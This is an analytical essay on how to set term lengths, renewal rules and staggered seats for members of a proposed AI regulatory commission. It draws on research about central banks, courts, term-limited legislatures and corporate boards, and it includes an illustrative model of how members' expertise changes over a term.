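The BIS judges the length of a term against the political cycle, and by that standard five or six years barely counts as long. Where elections come every four years, a five-year term always includes at least one, but a member could easily serve most of the term under a single government.

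Evidence that long terms produce better policy is thin. According to Walsh's *Central bank independence* (2005), the most widely used index of independence counts a long term for the bank's head as one of many factors, including rules on dismissal, the bank's goals and lending to the government. Developed economies with higher scores had lower inflation, but this reveals little about the effect of term length by itself, and the link may not be causal. Campillo and Miron found little role for independence after accounting for other differences between countries, and Posen argued that a public that hates inflation produces both low inflation and an independent bank.

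### The argument over fourteen years

In *Independence + Accountability* (2011), Waller, then research director at the St. Louis Fed and later a Fed governor, defends the Fed's 14-year terms. Waller argues that they shield the board from presidents and also make members more accountable, because members who make a promise will probably still be in office when the time comes to keep it, so others can hold them to it.

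The argument about promises applies quite well to AI. Suppose a commissioner approves a model, expecting its developer's safeguards to hold, and they fail three years later. It is useful for that commissioner to still be in office. With a two-year term, most members would leave before anyone knew whether their decisions had been right.

Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, accept that short-term politics should stay out of interest rate decisions, but they think the 14-year terms meant to ensure this give board members a reason to be more political. Almost nobody serves the full term, so members choose when to leave. They can resign under a president who will appoint a like-minded successor, or make decisions with a job in the administration in mind. Katz and Miran propose a single eight-year term, counted from the day the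 Senate confirms the member, and a four-year ban on working in the executive branch afterwards.

Katz and Miran's proposal also lets the president dismiss members at will, so an eight-year term doesn't guarantee eight years in office. They expect a new president to replace all seven governors early on, and they rely on the heads of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, who would all get a vote on interest rates, to outnumber the president's choices. An AI commission would have no regional banks to act as a counterweight, so copying the eight-year term and the dismissal rule would leave it with very little independence. Their argument about vacancies is stronger. A term has to be short enough that most members will finish it, because otherwise the timing of vacancies depends on when members choose to leave rather than on the dates set in law.

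*Robust Design Principles for Monetary Policy Committees*, a 2018 paper by former central bankers David Archer and Andrew Levin, considers terms of office in light of members' incentives. According to Croaking Cassandra, a blog that follows New Zealand's central bank, they favour non-renewable terms, with removal only for malfeasance or "grossly inadequate performance". Prasanna Gai, who drew on the paper when advising a review of Australia's central bank in 2023, recommended a single term of no more than five years.

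The blog objects that such a member faces almost no consequences for bad decisions, because the member can't be reappointed anyway and few laws allow dismissal over policy. Archer replied that he would allow dismissal for failed policy where the law states a clear objective and fault can be assessed without political interference. He thought price stability meets the first condition because a single number can express it. AI oversight does not yet have an objective that clear. The end of the term may therefore be the only routine chance to correct a poor appointment to an AI commission with single terms, which is a good reason to prefer five-year terms to 14-year ones.

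### An illustration: expertise over a term

None of these arguments accounts for how quickly technical knowledge becomes outdated. The calculation below illustrates that part of the problem, using assumed inputs chosen to be plausible.

Score a newcomer's frontier knowledge at 1 on the day of appointment and let it decay at a rate *d*, so that after *t* years it is exp(−*dt*). Institutional knowledge starts at 0 and grows towards 1 at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is 1 − exp(−*kt*). Add the two and take the average over a term of *T* years:

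1 + (1 − exp(−*dT*))/(*dT*) − (1 − exp(−*kT*))/(*kT*)

A newcomer scores 1 on the first day, as does a veteran who has learned the whole job but lost all frontier knowledge. The score rises above 1 in between, when a member has learned much of the job and is still fairly up to date.

Suppose frontier knowledge halves every two years and a member learns half the job in six months, which makes *d* about 0.35 and *k* about 1.39. The best term is then about two and a half years, with an average score of 1.39, compared with 1.15 for a 14-year term. If changing members had no drawbacks, this would be a strong case for short terms.

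But changing members can leave seats empty. If each change leaves a seat empty for six months, the seat is empty a fifth of the time with two-year terms and about 3 percent of the time with 14-year terms. Multiplying the score by *T*/(*T* + 0.5) accounts for this. The best term is then four to five years, with a score of 1.21, compared with 1.11 for 14 years.

Any length from three to eight years scores within about 3 percent of the best, so a drafter has little reason to prefer one to another on grounds of expertise. The drafter can therefore choose within that range based on independence, and pick a term that always spans an election.

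### What happens if AI changes faster

The table compares different rates of ageing to test whether faster change calls for shorter terms. Every figure allows for the six-month vacancy and is based on members learning half the job in six months.

| Frontier knowledge | 2-year term | 5-year term | 8-year term | 14-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every eight years | 1.26 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
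| Halves every two years | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Halves every year | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Halves every six months | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Halves every two years, yearly training restores half of what is lost | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| Halves every two years, yearly training restores all of it | 1.21 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.73 |

When the half-life of frontier knowledge falls from eight years to two, the best term shortens from about seven years to between four and five. But if the half-life is one year, the result barely changes with term length, at 1.03 for a five-year term and 1.02 for a 14-year term. At a half-life of six months, the longest term does best.

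Faster change in AI does not by itself favour short terms, because newcomers' knowledge ages too. The faster the field moves, the sooner a new member's knowledge goes out of date, but each replacement still leaves a seat empty for a time and brings in someone who has to learn the law and the procedures. If frontier knowledge has a half-life of six months, members lose it exactly as fast as they learn the job. Their combined knowledge of the frontier and the job then stays constant, so the only effect of replacing a member is the vacancy.

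Even without any vacancies, shortening the half-life from two years to one has a modest effect. The best term falls from two and a half years to a little under two, and its advantage over a 14-year term shrinks from 0.24 to 0.15.

The lesson depends on adding the two kinds of knowledge, which assumes that one can make up for a lack of the other. This is reasonable for a committee, where a member who knows the law can work with one who knows the models. A single administrator may need both at once, so multiplying them would describe that job better. With multiplication and the same six-month vacancy, the best term is just under three years if frontier knowledge halves every two years, and about two years if it halves every year. A 14-year term then scores less than half as much as the best one. Fast-moving technology is therefore a stronger reason for short terms at an agency with one head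 than at a commission with five or seven members.

The best term for a committee also depends on how fast members learn. It rises from between four and five years to about six and a half if they need a full year to learn half the job, which may be more realistic for a body that has to understand several secretive companies.

### What regular training changes

The calculation so far assumes that members never update their knowledge. The last two rows of the table assume instead that they spend some time each year catching up, for example by working alongside the people who test new models. If this restores even half of the frontier knowledge they have lost, the score rises with every extra year of service, and a 14-year term scores 1.57, compared with 1.43 for a five-year term.

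Training takes members away from their work. But even if it took a month of every year, the five-year score would fall only from 1.43 to about 1.31, which is still higher than the best score for a term of any length without training. A drafter who wants up-to-date members would therefore do better to require training by law than to shorten the term by a year or two.

No one knows whether a month of training a year could restore half of the expertise a member had lost, especially since members would mostly learn by watching. Much of the best training would also have to come from the companies the body oversees, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

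### What the calculation leaves out

The score measures what members know. Its largest omission is Waller and Walsh's concern that even a knowledgeable member may want something the public no longer wants. Training does not address that, or the risk that members grow too close to the firms they oversee, which Huang and Hilary thought was why long-serving company directors did worse. If training keeps knowledge fresh, these become the main arguments against very long terms.

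The calculation also starts every newcomer at 1, which is only right if the body can always hire someone fully up to date. The people who know most about current systems may prefer to stay at the companies that build them. A body that can only attract people who left the field two years earlier would gain much less from each replacement, so its best term would be longer. But someone promoted from the body's own staff would already know much of the job, which would make a short term less wasteful.

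The six-month vacancy is a guess. A rule that let members stay until a successor arrived would shorten it, and a deadlocked legislature could make it much longer. The calculation also assumes that everyone serves a full term, but members of the Fed's board seldom do.

Finally, the calculation assumes an unlimited supply of good candidates. A commission with five full-time seats would need 25 appointments in a decade if terms lasted two years, ten if they lasted five, and about four if they lasted 14. *Decision-making structures*, a chapter of the BIS study, reports that even quite large countries have struggled after some years to find suitable outsiders for their interest-rate committees. The BIS still supports limited terms for outsiders, because they become insiders over time, and faster in a full-time post. The pool is even smaller for AI, since many people with the right knowledge work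 for, or hold shares in, the companies that the commission would oversee.

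## Deciding whether members may serve again

A five-year term that a member can renew once may become a ten-year term with a review in the middle. When qualified candidates are scarce, drafters have good reason to let capable members stay. But whoever decides on renewal then has the kind of influence over the member that fixed terms are meant to remove.

### Four rules

The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board can each serve only one eight-year term. A Federal Reserve governor can serve only one full 14-year term, but can first serve out the rest of a departed governor's term. Alan Greenspan did this, joining the board in 1987, beginning a full term in 1992 and leaving in 2006, after more than 18 years. The Bank of England's external members, who come from outside its staff, can serve two three-year terms. Some other bodies set no limit on the number of terms.

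| Rule | Example | Longest possible service | When a member can hope for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term only | European Central Bank executive board | 8 years | Never |
| One full term, after any unexpired term | Federal Reserve governors | Just under 28 years | While serving out someone else's term |
| Limited number of terms | Bank of England external members | 6 years | In the first term |
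| No limit | EU Scientific Panel | None | In every term |

Most countries let their central bank governor serve again. In the 2025 survey reported by Central Banking, half of 64 central banks put no limit on a governor's consecutive terms, 42.2 percent allowed two, and three banks (4.7 percent) allowed only one.

The Federal Reserve's exception makes it easier to fill seats that open late in a term. Few good candidates would give up a career for a seat with eight months left if taking it ruled out a full term. A drafter can limit the exception to people who served less than half of someone else's term. With five-year terms, nobody could then serve more than seven and a half years.

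### What a member stands to lose

Suppose a member values another term at *V*, and an unwelcome vote lowers the chance of getting it by *q*. The member's expected loss from the vote is then *q* × *V*. The loss is zero if the law allows no second term, and close to zero if the person deciding on renewal never learns how the member voted or doesn't care about the case.

A member in a last term escapes this problem but also loses a reason to work hard or listen to criticism. The member may still want something else from the government, such as a judgeship or a post in a ministry, so a ban on renewal removes only one of the rewards a government can offer. Companies can also offer members jobs. Hansen and McMahon found that Bank of England members near the end of a term voted no differently, which gives some reassurance.

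Research on renewal itself comes mostly from courts, where judges cast thousands of votes and the rules vary from place to place.

### What judges do when they need reappointment

*Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd, 2009) analysed more than 28,000 decisions by over 470 state supreme court judges in all fifty US states between 1995 and 1998. It compared judges who needed the governor or the legislature to reappoint them with judges who faced only an unopposed yes-or-no public vote, which about 99 percent of judges survive. The comparison accounted for each judge's ideology and years in office, the type of case and the politics of the state.

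When a governor's office or a state agency was a party to the case, judges who needed the governor's reappointment were about 7 percentage points more likely to vote for it, and judges who needed the legislature's reappointment were 8 points more likely. Shepherd describes the differences as consistent but not large. The effect can be larger when a committee decides by majority vote. If five members each have an even chance of siding with the government, the government wins half the time. If pressure raises each member's chance to 57 percent, and they vote independently, it wins 63 percent of the time.

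Judges who needed the governor to renew them became about 1.6 points more likely to favour the government with each year closer to renewal. This is Shepherd's best evidence that the pattern does not simply come from governors choosing judges who already agree with them, since loyalty to the person who appointed them should, if anything, be strongest at the start. In California and New Hampshire, where the governor chose judges but did not decide whether they stayed, judges were less likely than the comparison group to side with the government.

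Shepherd also reports that the effect disappears when judges reach their last term before compulsory retirement. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate for judges under governors fell only from 6 points to 4, and the last-term sample was about a tenth the size of the main one. The pressure may have faded, or the smaller sample may have been too noisy to detect it. Judges under legislatures still favoured the government by 11 points in their last term, which Shepherd attributes to political loyalty. A ban on renewal would not reduce that loyalty, because it comes from the original choice of member.

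An average can also hide pressure in particular cases. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (Harvey and Yntiso, 2021) found that as judges neared reappointment, their votes for the defendant fell by about half in appeals that involved Black defendants and all-white panels of judges, but didn't change in other cases. The study compared the same judges at different times before reappointment, so differences between judges can't explain the result. An AI commission might likewise handle a hundred routine filings independently but give in to pressure over the one model that the government badly wants released.

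### A court that abolished renewal

A 2010 reform at the European Court of Human Rights came close to being an experiment on reappointment. Judges had served six-year terms and could serve again only if their own government renominated them. The reform replaced these with a single nine-year term, including for judges already on the court. Because judges sit on cases against the state that nominated them, researchers could check whether they became less protective of that state after the change.

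Judges deferred to their home states significantly less after the reform, according to a summary of Stiansen's results in *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023). In *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen had seen a reason to expect little change, because governments could still reward loyal judges with other posts.

*Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) examines the separate opinions that judges write alongside the court's judgments. After the reform introduced single terms, judges wrote more of these opinions, and more of them criticised the state that had appointed the judge, while fewer defended it. Judges with single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their own state on how to fix it.

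The reform both lengthened terms by three years and ended renewal, so some of the new independence may come from the extra time. For a drafter, the two changes belong together anyway, because ending renewal without lengthening the term would lose experience. The court's results are the best evidence that a single long term makes members more independent of the government that chose them.

### Secret votes and expert reviews

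If a government can't see how a member voted, it can't punish the member for it. Judges on the Court of Justice of the European Union serve renewable six-year terms, and the court publishes its judgments without revealing who voted for them. Hermansen and Naurin studied all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when a judge's term ended and the government could choose whether to keep the judge.

Governments reappointed judges 73 percent of the time. But on the higher court, the odds of replacement more than doubled if the prime minister's party had changed between conservative and social democratic since the original appointment. Keeping individual votes secret didn't protect the judges, because a new government could guess a judge's views from the party that had made the appointment. Some judges may have wanted to retire, which the study could account for only indirectly, through their age,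 length of service and attendance. However, political change didn't predict mid-term resignations, which suggests that governments were responsible for the replacements at the end of terms.

Hermansen and Naurin found that influential judges on the higher court, those who had handled more of the important cases than their colleagues, were much less likely to lose their seats. That court's president chooses which judge will steer each case and draft the judgment. They found no such effect on the lower court, where judges are more interchangeable. They point out that this protection has a drawback, since judges who owe their influence to the court's leadership come to depend on it.

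Since 2010, a committee of senior judges has also reviewed each candidate for the court. By 2022 it had given 28 unfavourable opinions out of 214, all on new nominees rather than sitting judges seeking another term. Adding an expert review to a renewal is therefore unlikely to remove many members.

Reviewers also need something to measure. The committee judges sitting members mainly on how productively they handle cases. Cheruvu, Fjelstul and colleagues formally model the effects of this in *How do merit commissions affect judicial behavior?* In their model, less able judges who want to stay finish cases faster and write worse opinions. A commission that renewed AI overseers according to how many model evaluations they completed could likewise get faster but worse evaluations from its less able members.

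### When a limit forces everyone out

In the early 1990s, 21 US states limited how long state legislators could serve. Critics feared that inexperienced members would have to rely on permanent staff and lobbyists. An AI commission with a strict limit on terms could face the same problem.

Term limits had barred legislators from running again in 11 states by 2002, when Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all fifty states for *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006). They found that the limits had almost no effect on the types of people who won seats, but shifted power towards governors and state agencies and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. In *On the Outside Looking In*, lobbyists surveyed in five states with term limits strongly agreed that influence had moved from the legislature to the governor, the agencies and interest groups.

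The claim that lobbyists and staff took over has less support. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* describes the results for lobbyists as mixed, because they had to introduce themselves to sceptical new members every couple of years, and finds little evidence that staff imposed their views on newcomers. Both surveys also recorded opinions about power, which may differ from what happened to particular laws.

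Legislators with limited terms reported paying less attention to their own districts and more to their conscience and the state as a whole. This resembles what happened at the European Court of Human Rights, but the evidence here is self-reported.

The danger is greater for an AI commission because a new commissioner may find that only the developer knows how its latest model behaves, whereas a new state legislator can learn about school budgets from many people. If experienced colleagues have all reached their limit, the new commissioner will learn mainly from the developer. The legislatures' experience is therefore a warning against limits so short that no member has seen a company's promises tested.

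### Members who stay too long

The opposite danger is entrenchment, and the usual remedy is a cap with exceptions. Under the UK's code on public appointments, people should not generally serve more than two consecutive terms or more than ten years in one post, according to the Office of the Commissioner for Public Appointments' *Length of tenure* (2026). A minister may exceed these limits in exceptional circumstances, such as a crisis or a major reform of the body, but must notify the commissioner before announcing the decision. Ministers made 41 such exceptions in 2024–25. Exceptions are therefore in regular use, though it is hard to interpret the figure without knowing how many appointments reached the limit that year. The notice requirement makes each exception visible while leaving the choice with the minister.

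Governments can also keep members in office longer by changing the law. Kosař and Leisure describe in *Judicial Overstay* how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary packed the Constitutional Court, then lengthened its judges' terms and raised their retirement age. In Brazil, an amendment that raised the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 75 prevented President Dilma Rousseff from choosing new judges. An AI law could guard against this by applying any extension only to members appointed after the extension passes.

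Even a single term can be extended. In April 2026 the parliamentary assembly that elects the European Court of Human Rights' judges backed a proposal to limit extensions beyond the nine-year term to one year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Bid to improve ECtHR judge-selection process* (2026). The existing extensions were "automatic and indefinite".

A limit on terms works less well when members choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Departing members can pick people who think as they do, so the body's views can stay the same. Annual re-election by colleagues also puts pressure on trustees to agree, because one who often dissents could lose the seat within a year. A self-selecting body that limits terms also needs to give outsiders some say over new members, ideally people from outside the company it oversees.

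The main argument for letting members serve again is that no one else may have their experience. In a field as new as AI oversight, the first people to finish a term will be almost the only ones who have done the job. When South Africa's central bank governor, Lesetja Kganyago, received a third term, a columnist in Daily Maverick's *After the Bell* was delighted, partly because the term would carry him through two election cycles. Hermansen and Naurin found that most of the high-performing judges in their data were in their second term.

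We can test this argument with the earlier calculation of expertise, again assuming that frontier knowledge halves every two years. Suppose a five-year term ends and the appointing authority can either keep the member for another five years or appoint someone new after leaving the seat empty for six months. Without training, the veteran's score averages 1.08 over the next five years and the newcomer's averages 1.21, including the empty months. If yearly training restores half of the frontier knowledge that members lose, the veteran scores 1.65 and the newcomer 1.41. Experience therefore justifies renewal only if the body keeps its members up to date.

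A drafter can still get the benefit of experience without allowing renewal by making the single term longer. One eight-year term lasts as long as two four-year terms, and members don't have to please anyone halfway through to be reappointed. The drawback is losing the chance to drop a poor member after four years. For people who make binding decisions about powerful companies, the evidence from courts justifies accepting that drawback.

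### Renewal on the EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel has the most open-ended renewal rule of the AI bodies described earlier. The European Commission, which the panel advises, decides every two years which members stay, and its regulation sets no criteria for renewal.

If the Commission renewed experts at the same rate that EU governments have kept their judges, 73 percent, it would replace about 16 of the 60 every two years. The average expert would serve a little over seven years, and about one in five would stay for more than ten. A limit of two terms would cut the average to three and a half years.

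The Commission also controls who becomes influential on the panel. After consulting the chair, it chooses a lead expert and up to two contributors for each task. Members who prepare a qualified alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. An expert who wants interesting work, pay and another term therefore has reason to keep a good relationship with the Commission.

This could affect the panel's most important power, issuing alerts. An alert needs the support of 31 of the 60 experts. If 40 experts thought a model dangerous enough for an alert, but ten of them withheld their support because renewal was a few months away, the alert would fail by one vote.

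The danger is smaller than for full-time commissioners, because most of the experts could lose the seat and keep their university posts. The Commission enforces the AI Act and will often welcome an alert, so experts would feel the pressure mainly when the Commission wanted to avoid a dispute with a developer or the developer's home government.

The regulation requires experts to put in the necessary effort, but its narrow grounds for dismissal do not include idleness, so the simplest way to drop an expert who does no work is not to renew them. Idle experts make it harder to issue an alert, because an alert needs a majority of all the members, including those who are absent.

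A single four-year term would suit the panel better than repeated two-year terms. Experts would have as much time as two terms give them now, without having to worry about renewal. The Commission would then need another way to deal with idle experts, such as a rule removing members who miss a set number of votes.

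## Staggering the seats

After setting how long members serve and whether they can serve again, a drafter chooses how to space the vacancies. The spacing determines how many members each government can appoint.

### Building the schedule

With *n* seats and a term of *T* years, one seat should open every *T*/*n* years. Five seats with five-year terms produce one vacancy a year. Other combinations are more awkward. The European Central Bank's executive board has six seats and eight-year terms, so an even schedule would open a seat every 16 months, at a different time of year from the last.

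Drafters can avoid this by making the term a multiple of the number of seats, or by filling seats in batches. The Central Bank Governance Group, in which up to nine central bank governors compare how their institutions work, uses batches. BIS's *Charter* gives the group's members renewable three-year terms and limits elections to three members a year.

The first members need terms of different lengths to stagger the seats. On a five-seat commission that opens in January 2028, they could serve one, two, three, four and five years, and everyone after them would serve five. Few good candidates would give up a career for one year, so the law could instead set first terms of three to seven years, which would still produce one vacancy a year from 2031. The European Central Bank's first board members, appointed in 1998, had terms of four to eight years.

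A government that assigns the first terms can give its favourites the longest ones. US senators avoided this problem in 1789 by drawing lots for terms of two, four and six years, and an AI law could require the same. If the law also bans renewal, it should let members who drew less than half a full term serve again.

A replacement should serve only the rest of the departing member's term. Suppose the member whose term ends in January 2031 resigns two years early and the successor gets a new five-year term. The new term would end in January 2034, when another seat is already due to open, so the commission would have two vacancies that month and none in 2031.

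After enough resignations, the dates when terms end become more or less random. A four-year government would then have about a one-in-three chance of filling all five seats, when under the original schedule it always filled four. On a seven-seat board with 14-year terms, it would have about a one-in-nine chance of filling a majority, up from two seats under the original schedule.

An existing regulator that takes on AI already has members on another timetable, so the law must also say when the new timetable starts. In *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*, Chilton, Epps and colleagues simulated several plans to replace life tenure on the US Supreme Court with staggered 18-year terms. Plans that began the new appointments immediately took an average of 16 years to complete the change, compared with 52 years for plans that waited for the sitting justices to leave. A regulator's members leave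 sooner than judges with life tenure, so the delay would be shorter, but waiting for all of them to leave could still postpone the new schedule by a full term.

### How many seats one government fills

A government that lasts *g* years fills about *gn*/*T* seats, so its turnover share is about *g*/*T* for any *n*. Enlarging a commission therefore doesn't reduce the share that one government chooses.

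The figures in the table hold if every member serves a full term and one government makes all the appointments. The last column shows the longest a newly elected government might have to wait before its appointees form a majority.

| Term | Seats | Four-year government fills | Eight-year government fills | Longest wait for a new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | Seven, as at the Federal Reserve | Two | Four | 8 years |
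| 10 years | Five | Two | Four | 6 years |
| 8 years | Six, as on the European Central Bank's board | Three | All | 5 years 4 months |
| 5 years | Five | Four | All | 3 years |
| 3 years | Nine, as in the BIS group | All | All | 2 years |

To stop a government that lasts *g* years from appointing a majority of an *n*-seat board, terms must be at least 2*gn*/(*n* − 1) years. For a four-year government, that means ten years with five seats, nine years and four months with seven, and nine years with nine. Adding seats shortens the minimum term slightly because a bare majority becomes a smaller fraction of the board. For an eight-year government, a seven-seat board needs terms of almost 19 years, longer than the Federal Reserve's 14-year terms.

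The four-to-five-year term that suits expertise does badly on this test, because a four-year government would fill at least 80 percent of the seats. By the earlier calculation, moving to ten years lowers the expertise score only slightly without training, from 1.21 to 1.15, and raises it if members train every year. The stronger objection to ten-year terms is that they make mistakes slower to correct.

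Romelli (2024), in *Notes on the Central Bank Independence*, scores the laws of 155 countries on a common index of central bank independence, which gives full marks only to terms longer than eight years and half marks to five-year terms. The index also gives a point to laws that require staggered terms, because staggering should provide continuity and reduce short-term political influence. But that question is one of 14 about the governor and board, and the board is one of six equally weighted topics, so staggering makes up just over 1 percent of the total score. Studies that link such scores to inflation therefore show almost nothing about the effect of staggering.

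No schedule limits the government that creates the commission, because it fills every seat at the start. In a five-seat commission with ten-year terms, for example, the first members might serve two, four, six, eight and ten years. If the founding government lasts four years, it also fills the first vacancy, and its appointees hold a majority until year eight, when its successors fill a third seat. Having other parties choose some of the first members would reduce this advantage.

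Dividing the power of appointment works at any length of term, because a government that chooses only three of seven seats can never appoint a majority. A parliamentary committee and a national academy of sciences, for example, could fill the other four, provided that the government doesn't control those bodies as well. The European Central Bank has a similar arrangement, because 21 national governors sit alongside its six board members on the council that sets interest rates.

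### Who gets the seats

The turnover share counts appointments, but a government's appointees don't all vote the way it wants. For most of two decades, Waller studied what kind of person gets a seat when parties compete over a board.

In Waller's 1989 model, each party appoints pure partisans. Staggering still helps, because anyone who knows the members already on the board can predict much of what it will do after an election. In Waller's 1992 model, the parties bargain over appointments: one nominates and the other can refuse. Just after an election, the nominating party gets a partisan. As the next election approaches, the other party is more willing to hold out in the hope of winning, so nominees become more moderate.

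The 1998 model of a three-member board combines the two ideas. In its simplest form, policy stops fluctuating. Waller also simulated a version in which elections come once every three periods, the length of a member's term. Policy lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with one party wanting 0 and the other 1. When the election winner sets policy directly, it jumps between the two extremes and its standard deviation is 0.497, compared with 0.121 under the board. *Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* (Waller, 2000) also reports substantial smoothing.

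In one stretch of the simulation, the board slows policy change after an election. The party that wants policy at 0 wins when policy stands at 0.63. Its first appointee is strongly partisan, at 0.19, but the two existing members remain, so policy only moves to 0.62. The next appointee has to be more moderate, at 0.41, and policy moves to 0.41, then to 0.36 in the following period. When a party wins re-election, policy moves much less, because the party has already moved it toward its goal.

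These results depend on the other party being able to reject nominees. When one party both nominates and confirms, it appoints pure partisans. In other simulations, Waller raised the frequency of one-party control from one period in 50 to one in five, and the standard deviation of policy rose from 0.05 to 0.25. One-party control is common in practice. The same party held the US presidency and Senate for 22 of the 44 years from 1952 to 1996, and in a parliamentary system the government usually controls the legislature.

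The 1998 paper suggests terms slightly longer than the electoral cycle, such as six years for a three-member board where elections come every four. One government would fill two of the three seats in four years. Waller counts quick turnover as a form of accountability, which is reasonable when the opposition has a veto. Without a veto, the government would control the board by the next election. An AI law in a parliamentary country would therefore also need a rule such as a two-thirds vote for each appointment to get the moderation Waller describes.

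In the model, the opposition never uses its veto, because the nominating party always offers someone just acceptable. Real legislatures do refuse nominees, as the US Senate did in 2016 when it declined even to consider Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. Under some of the plans that Chilton and colleagues simulated, 11 percent of the appointments to fill unexpected vacancies would come in the same conditions, in the last year of a presidency with the other party controlling the Senate.

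Under life tenure, President Carter appointed no justices in four years and President Trump appointed three in a single term, while a staggered court would give every president two per term. Presidents of one party had appointed at least three-quarters of the justices for 60 percent of the time since 1937, and in those simulations staggered terms cut that by almost half. But about 60 percent of new justices joined a court split five to four between the parties' appointees, so most vacancies would have put control at stake.

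A Cato Institute article warns that if a hostile Senate blocked nominations in 2025 and 2027, the president elected in 2028 could fill those two seats as well as the regular vacancies of 2029 and 2031, making four of the nine. A staggered schedule only works if someone fills each seat on time, so the law needs a default for when the legislature doesn't act. The drafter can also choose when in the electoral cycle seats fall vacant. In Waller's 1992 model, late vacancies are best because nominees are most moderate then, but the Garland case shows that these vacancies are also the easiest to block. The middle of a government's term is probably the safest time.

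### Reputations and promises

In *Thank you, John*, a speech given as a Federal Reserve governor, Waller (2025) traces this research back to a worry about Paul Volcker, the Fed chair who brought down high inflation in the early 1980s. If the public trusted Volcker personally, the central bank might have to start again when he left. Waller's answer was to place that trust in a board of current and past appointees, who serve long staggered terms and cannot be removed. Waller argues that this structure "has stood the test of time". Waller sits on that board, and the argument relies mainly on models, all of which assume that nobody can dismiss a member.

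Overlapping terms may also affect how members behave. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, modelled a committee of two members who serve overlapping two-period terms, so one is always new and the other is about to leave. Some members are hawks, who always vote for zero inflation, and the others are doves, who would like to raise output with surprise inflation. The public can't tell which kind a newcomer is, so a dove may vote like a hawk at first. This lowers the inflation people expect later, which makes surprise inflation more worthwhile in the dove's final period.

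A dove will give up a reputation for strictness if a shock is large enough, so the committee is fairly strict in normal times but still responds to emergencies. Mihov and Sibert compared it with a strict zero-inflation rule and with a single dove free to act. When the rule and the single dove performed equally badly, the committee did better than both, whatever the mix of hawks and doves among the candidates.

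In similar models with one policymaker, inflation tends to be low early in a dove's tenure and high at the end. Overlapping terms soften this pattern because somebody on the committee always has a reputation to build. If AI commissioners behave as Bank of England newcomers did, a commission whose members all started together would be unusually strict in its first year and then relax all at once. Developers could save their riskiest applications for the second half of the term. They would have less reason to wait if the terms were staggered.

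Shamloo (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Policy with Overlapping Generations of Policymakers*, considers committee members who can keep their own promises about future policy but can't bind their successors, so every newcomer wants a fresh start. If the whole committee changes at once, its promises have no force beyond that date. The slower the turnover, the closer policy comes to that of a committee that always keeps its promises.

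How much this matters depends on the model's parameter values. With Shamloo's main set, the benefit rises steadily with the share of older members, whereas an earlier study by Schaumburg and Tambalotti found that a little commitment achieves most of the gain. It also matters how the committee decides. If members vote, promises hold until the people who made them lose their majority, then fail all at once.

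An AI commission might tell developers that safety tests they run this year will count towards approval next year. A new cohort of commissioners could drop that policy as soon as it took office. The commission could reduce the risk by writing the policy into a formal rule, but a commission that is still learning will leave many things to its discretion.

### Slower correction

Staggered terms protect a board from brief swings in opinion, but they also slow its response to justified changes of mind. On a five-seat commission with staggered ten-year terms, a new government could wait six years to appoint a majority, which is longer than the four years ChatGPT has existed. If the founding members had badly underestimated what AI systems could do, most of them would still be deciding policy after their mistake had become obvious to others.

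Waller suggests that when society can't tell a lasting change in its views from a temporary one, it may well prefer a staggered board, which follows the public only after several elections have gone the same way. This protection against temporary shifts is less useful for AI, since new technology seldom reverses. A legislature can still correct a commission without replacing its members by changing the law the commission applies. That takes a majority and some time, but often less than six years.

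Most of the research on whether staggered terms protect members who should be replaced looks at company boards. Directors on a typical staggered board serve three-year terms, and shareholders elect a third of them each year. Anthropic's board may one day adopt this pattern. An investor who buys most of the shares in such a company usually has to win two annual elections to control the board. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian reported in 2002 that an effective staggered board nearly doubled the odds that a company facing a hostile bid would stay independent.

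Researchers disagree about whether staggered boards harm shareholders. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards were worth less than comparable companies without them. Some of these companies may have adopted staggered boards because they were already weak and feared a takeover, which would produce the same pattern. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe therefore followed companies over several decades. In 2017 they reported that a company's value tended to rise after it staggered its board and fall after it stopped, especially where research mattered to the business. They argued that a staggered board lets a company commit to long projects.

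A 2010 court case seemed to offer a cleaner test. A Delaware judge weakened staggered boards, and a higher court reversed the ruling weeks later. Cohen and Charles Wang found that the share prices of affected companies moved as though investors disliked staggering. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov replied that the result depended on very small companies. Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon later found that staggering had no significant effect on company value after accounting for other differences between companies.

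Researchers agree that staggering makes a board harder to replace, but disagree about whether that is bad on average. Staggering protects good and poor boards equally. An AI commission has no share price or rival bidder with money at stake, both of which help expose poor company directors. A commission with long staggered terms therefore needs some other way to remove a member who is plainly failing.

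### A schedule that drifted: the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank gives every new board member a full eight-year term, even one who replaces somebody who left early, so early departures change when seats open. One seat has always gone to a German. Otmar Issing left it in May 2006 after a full term, and the next three holders, Jürgen Stark, Jörg Asmussen and Sabine Lautenschläger, all resigned early. Each successor started a new eight-year term, so the term of the current holder, Isabel Schnabel, was due to end in December 2027, the same year as those of the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, and its chief economist, Philip Lane. If successors had served only unexpired terms, the seat would have opened in May 2022 and again in May 2030.

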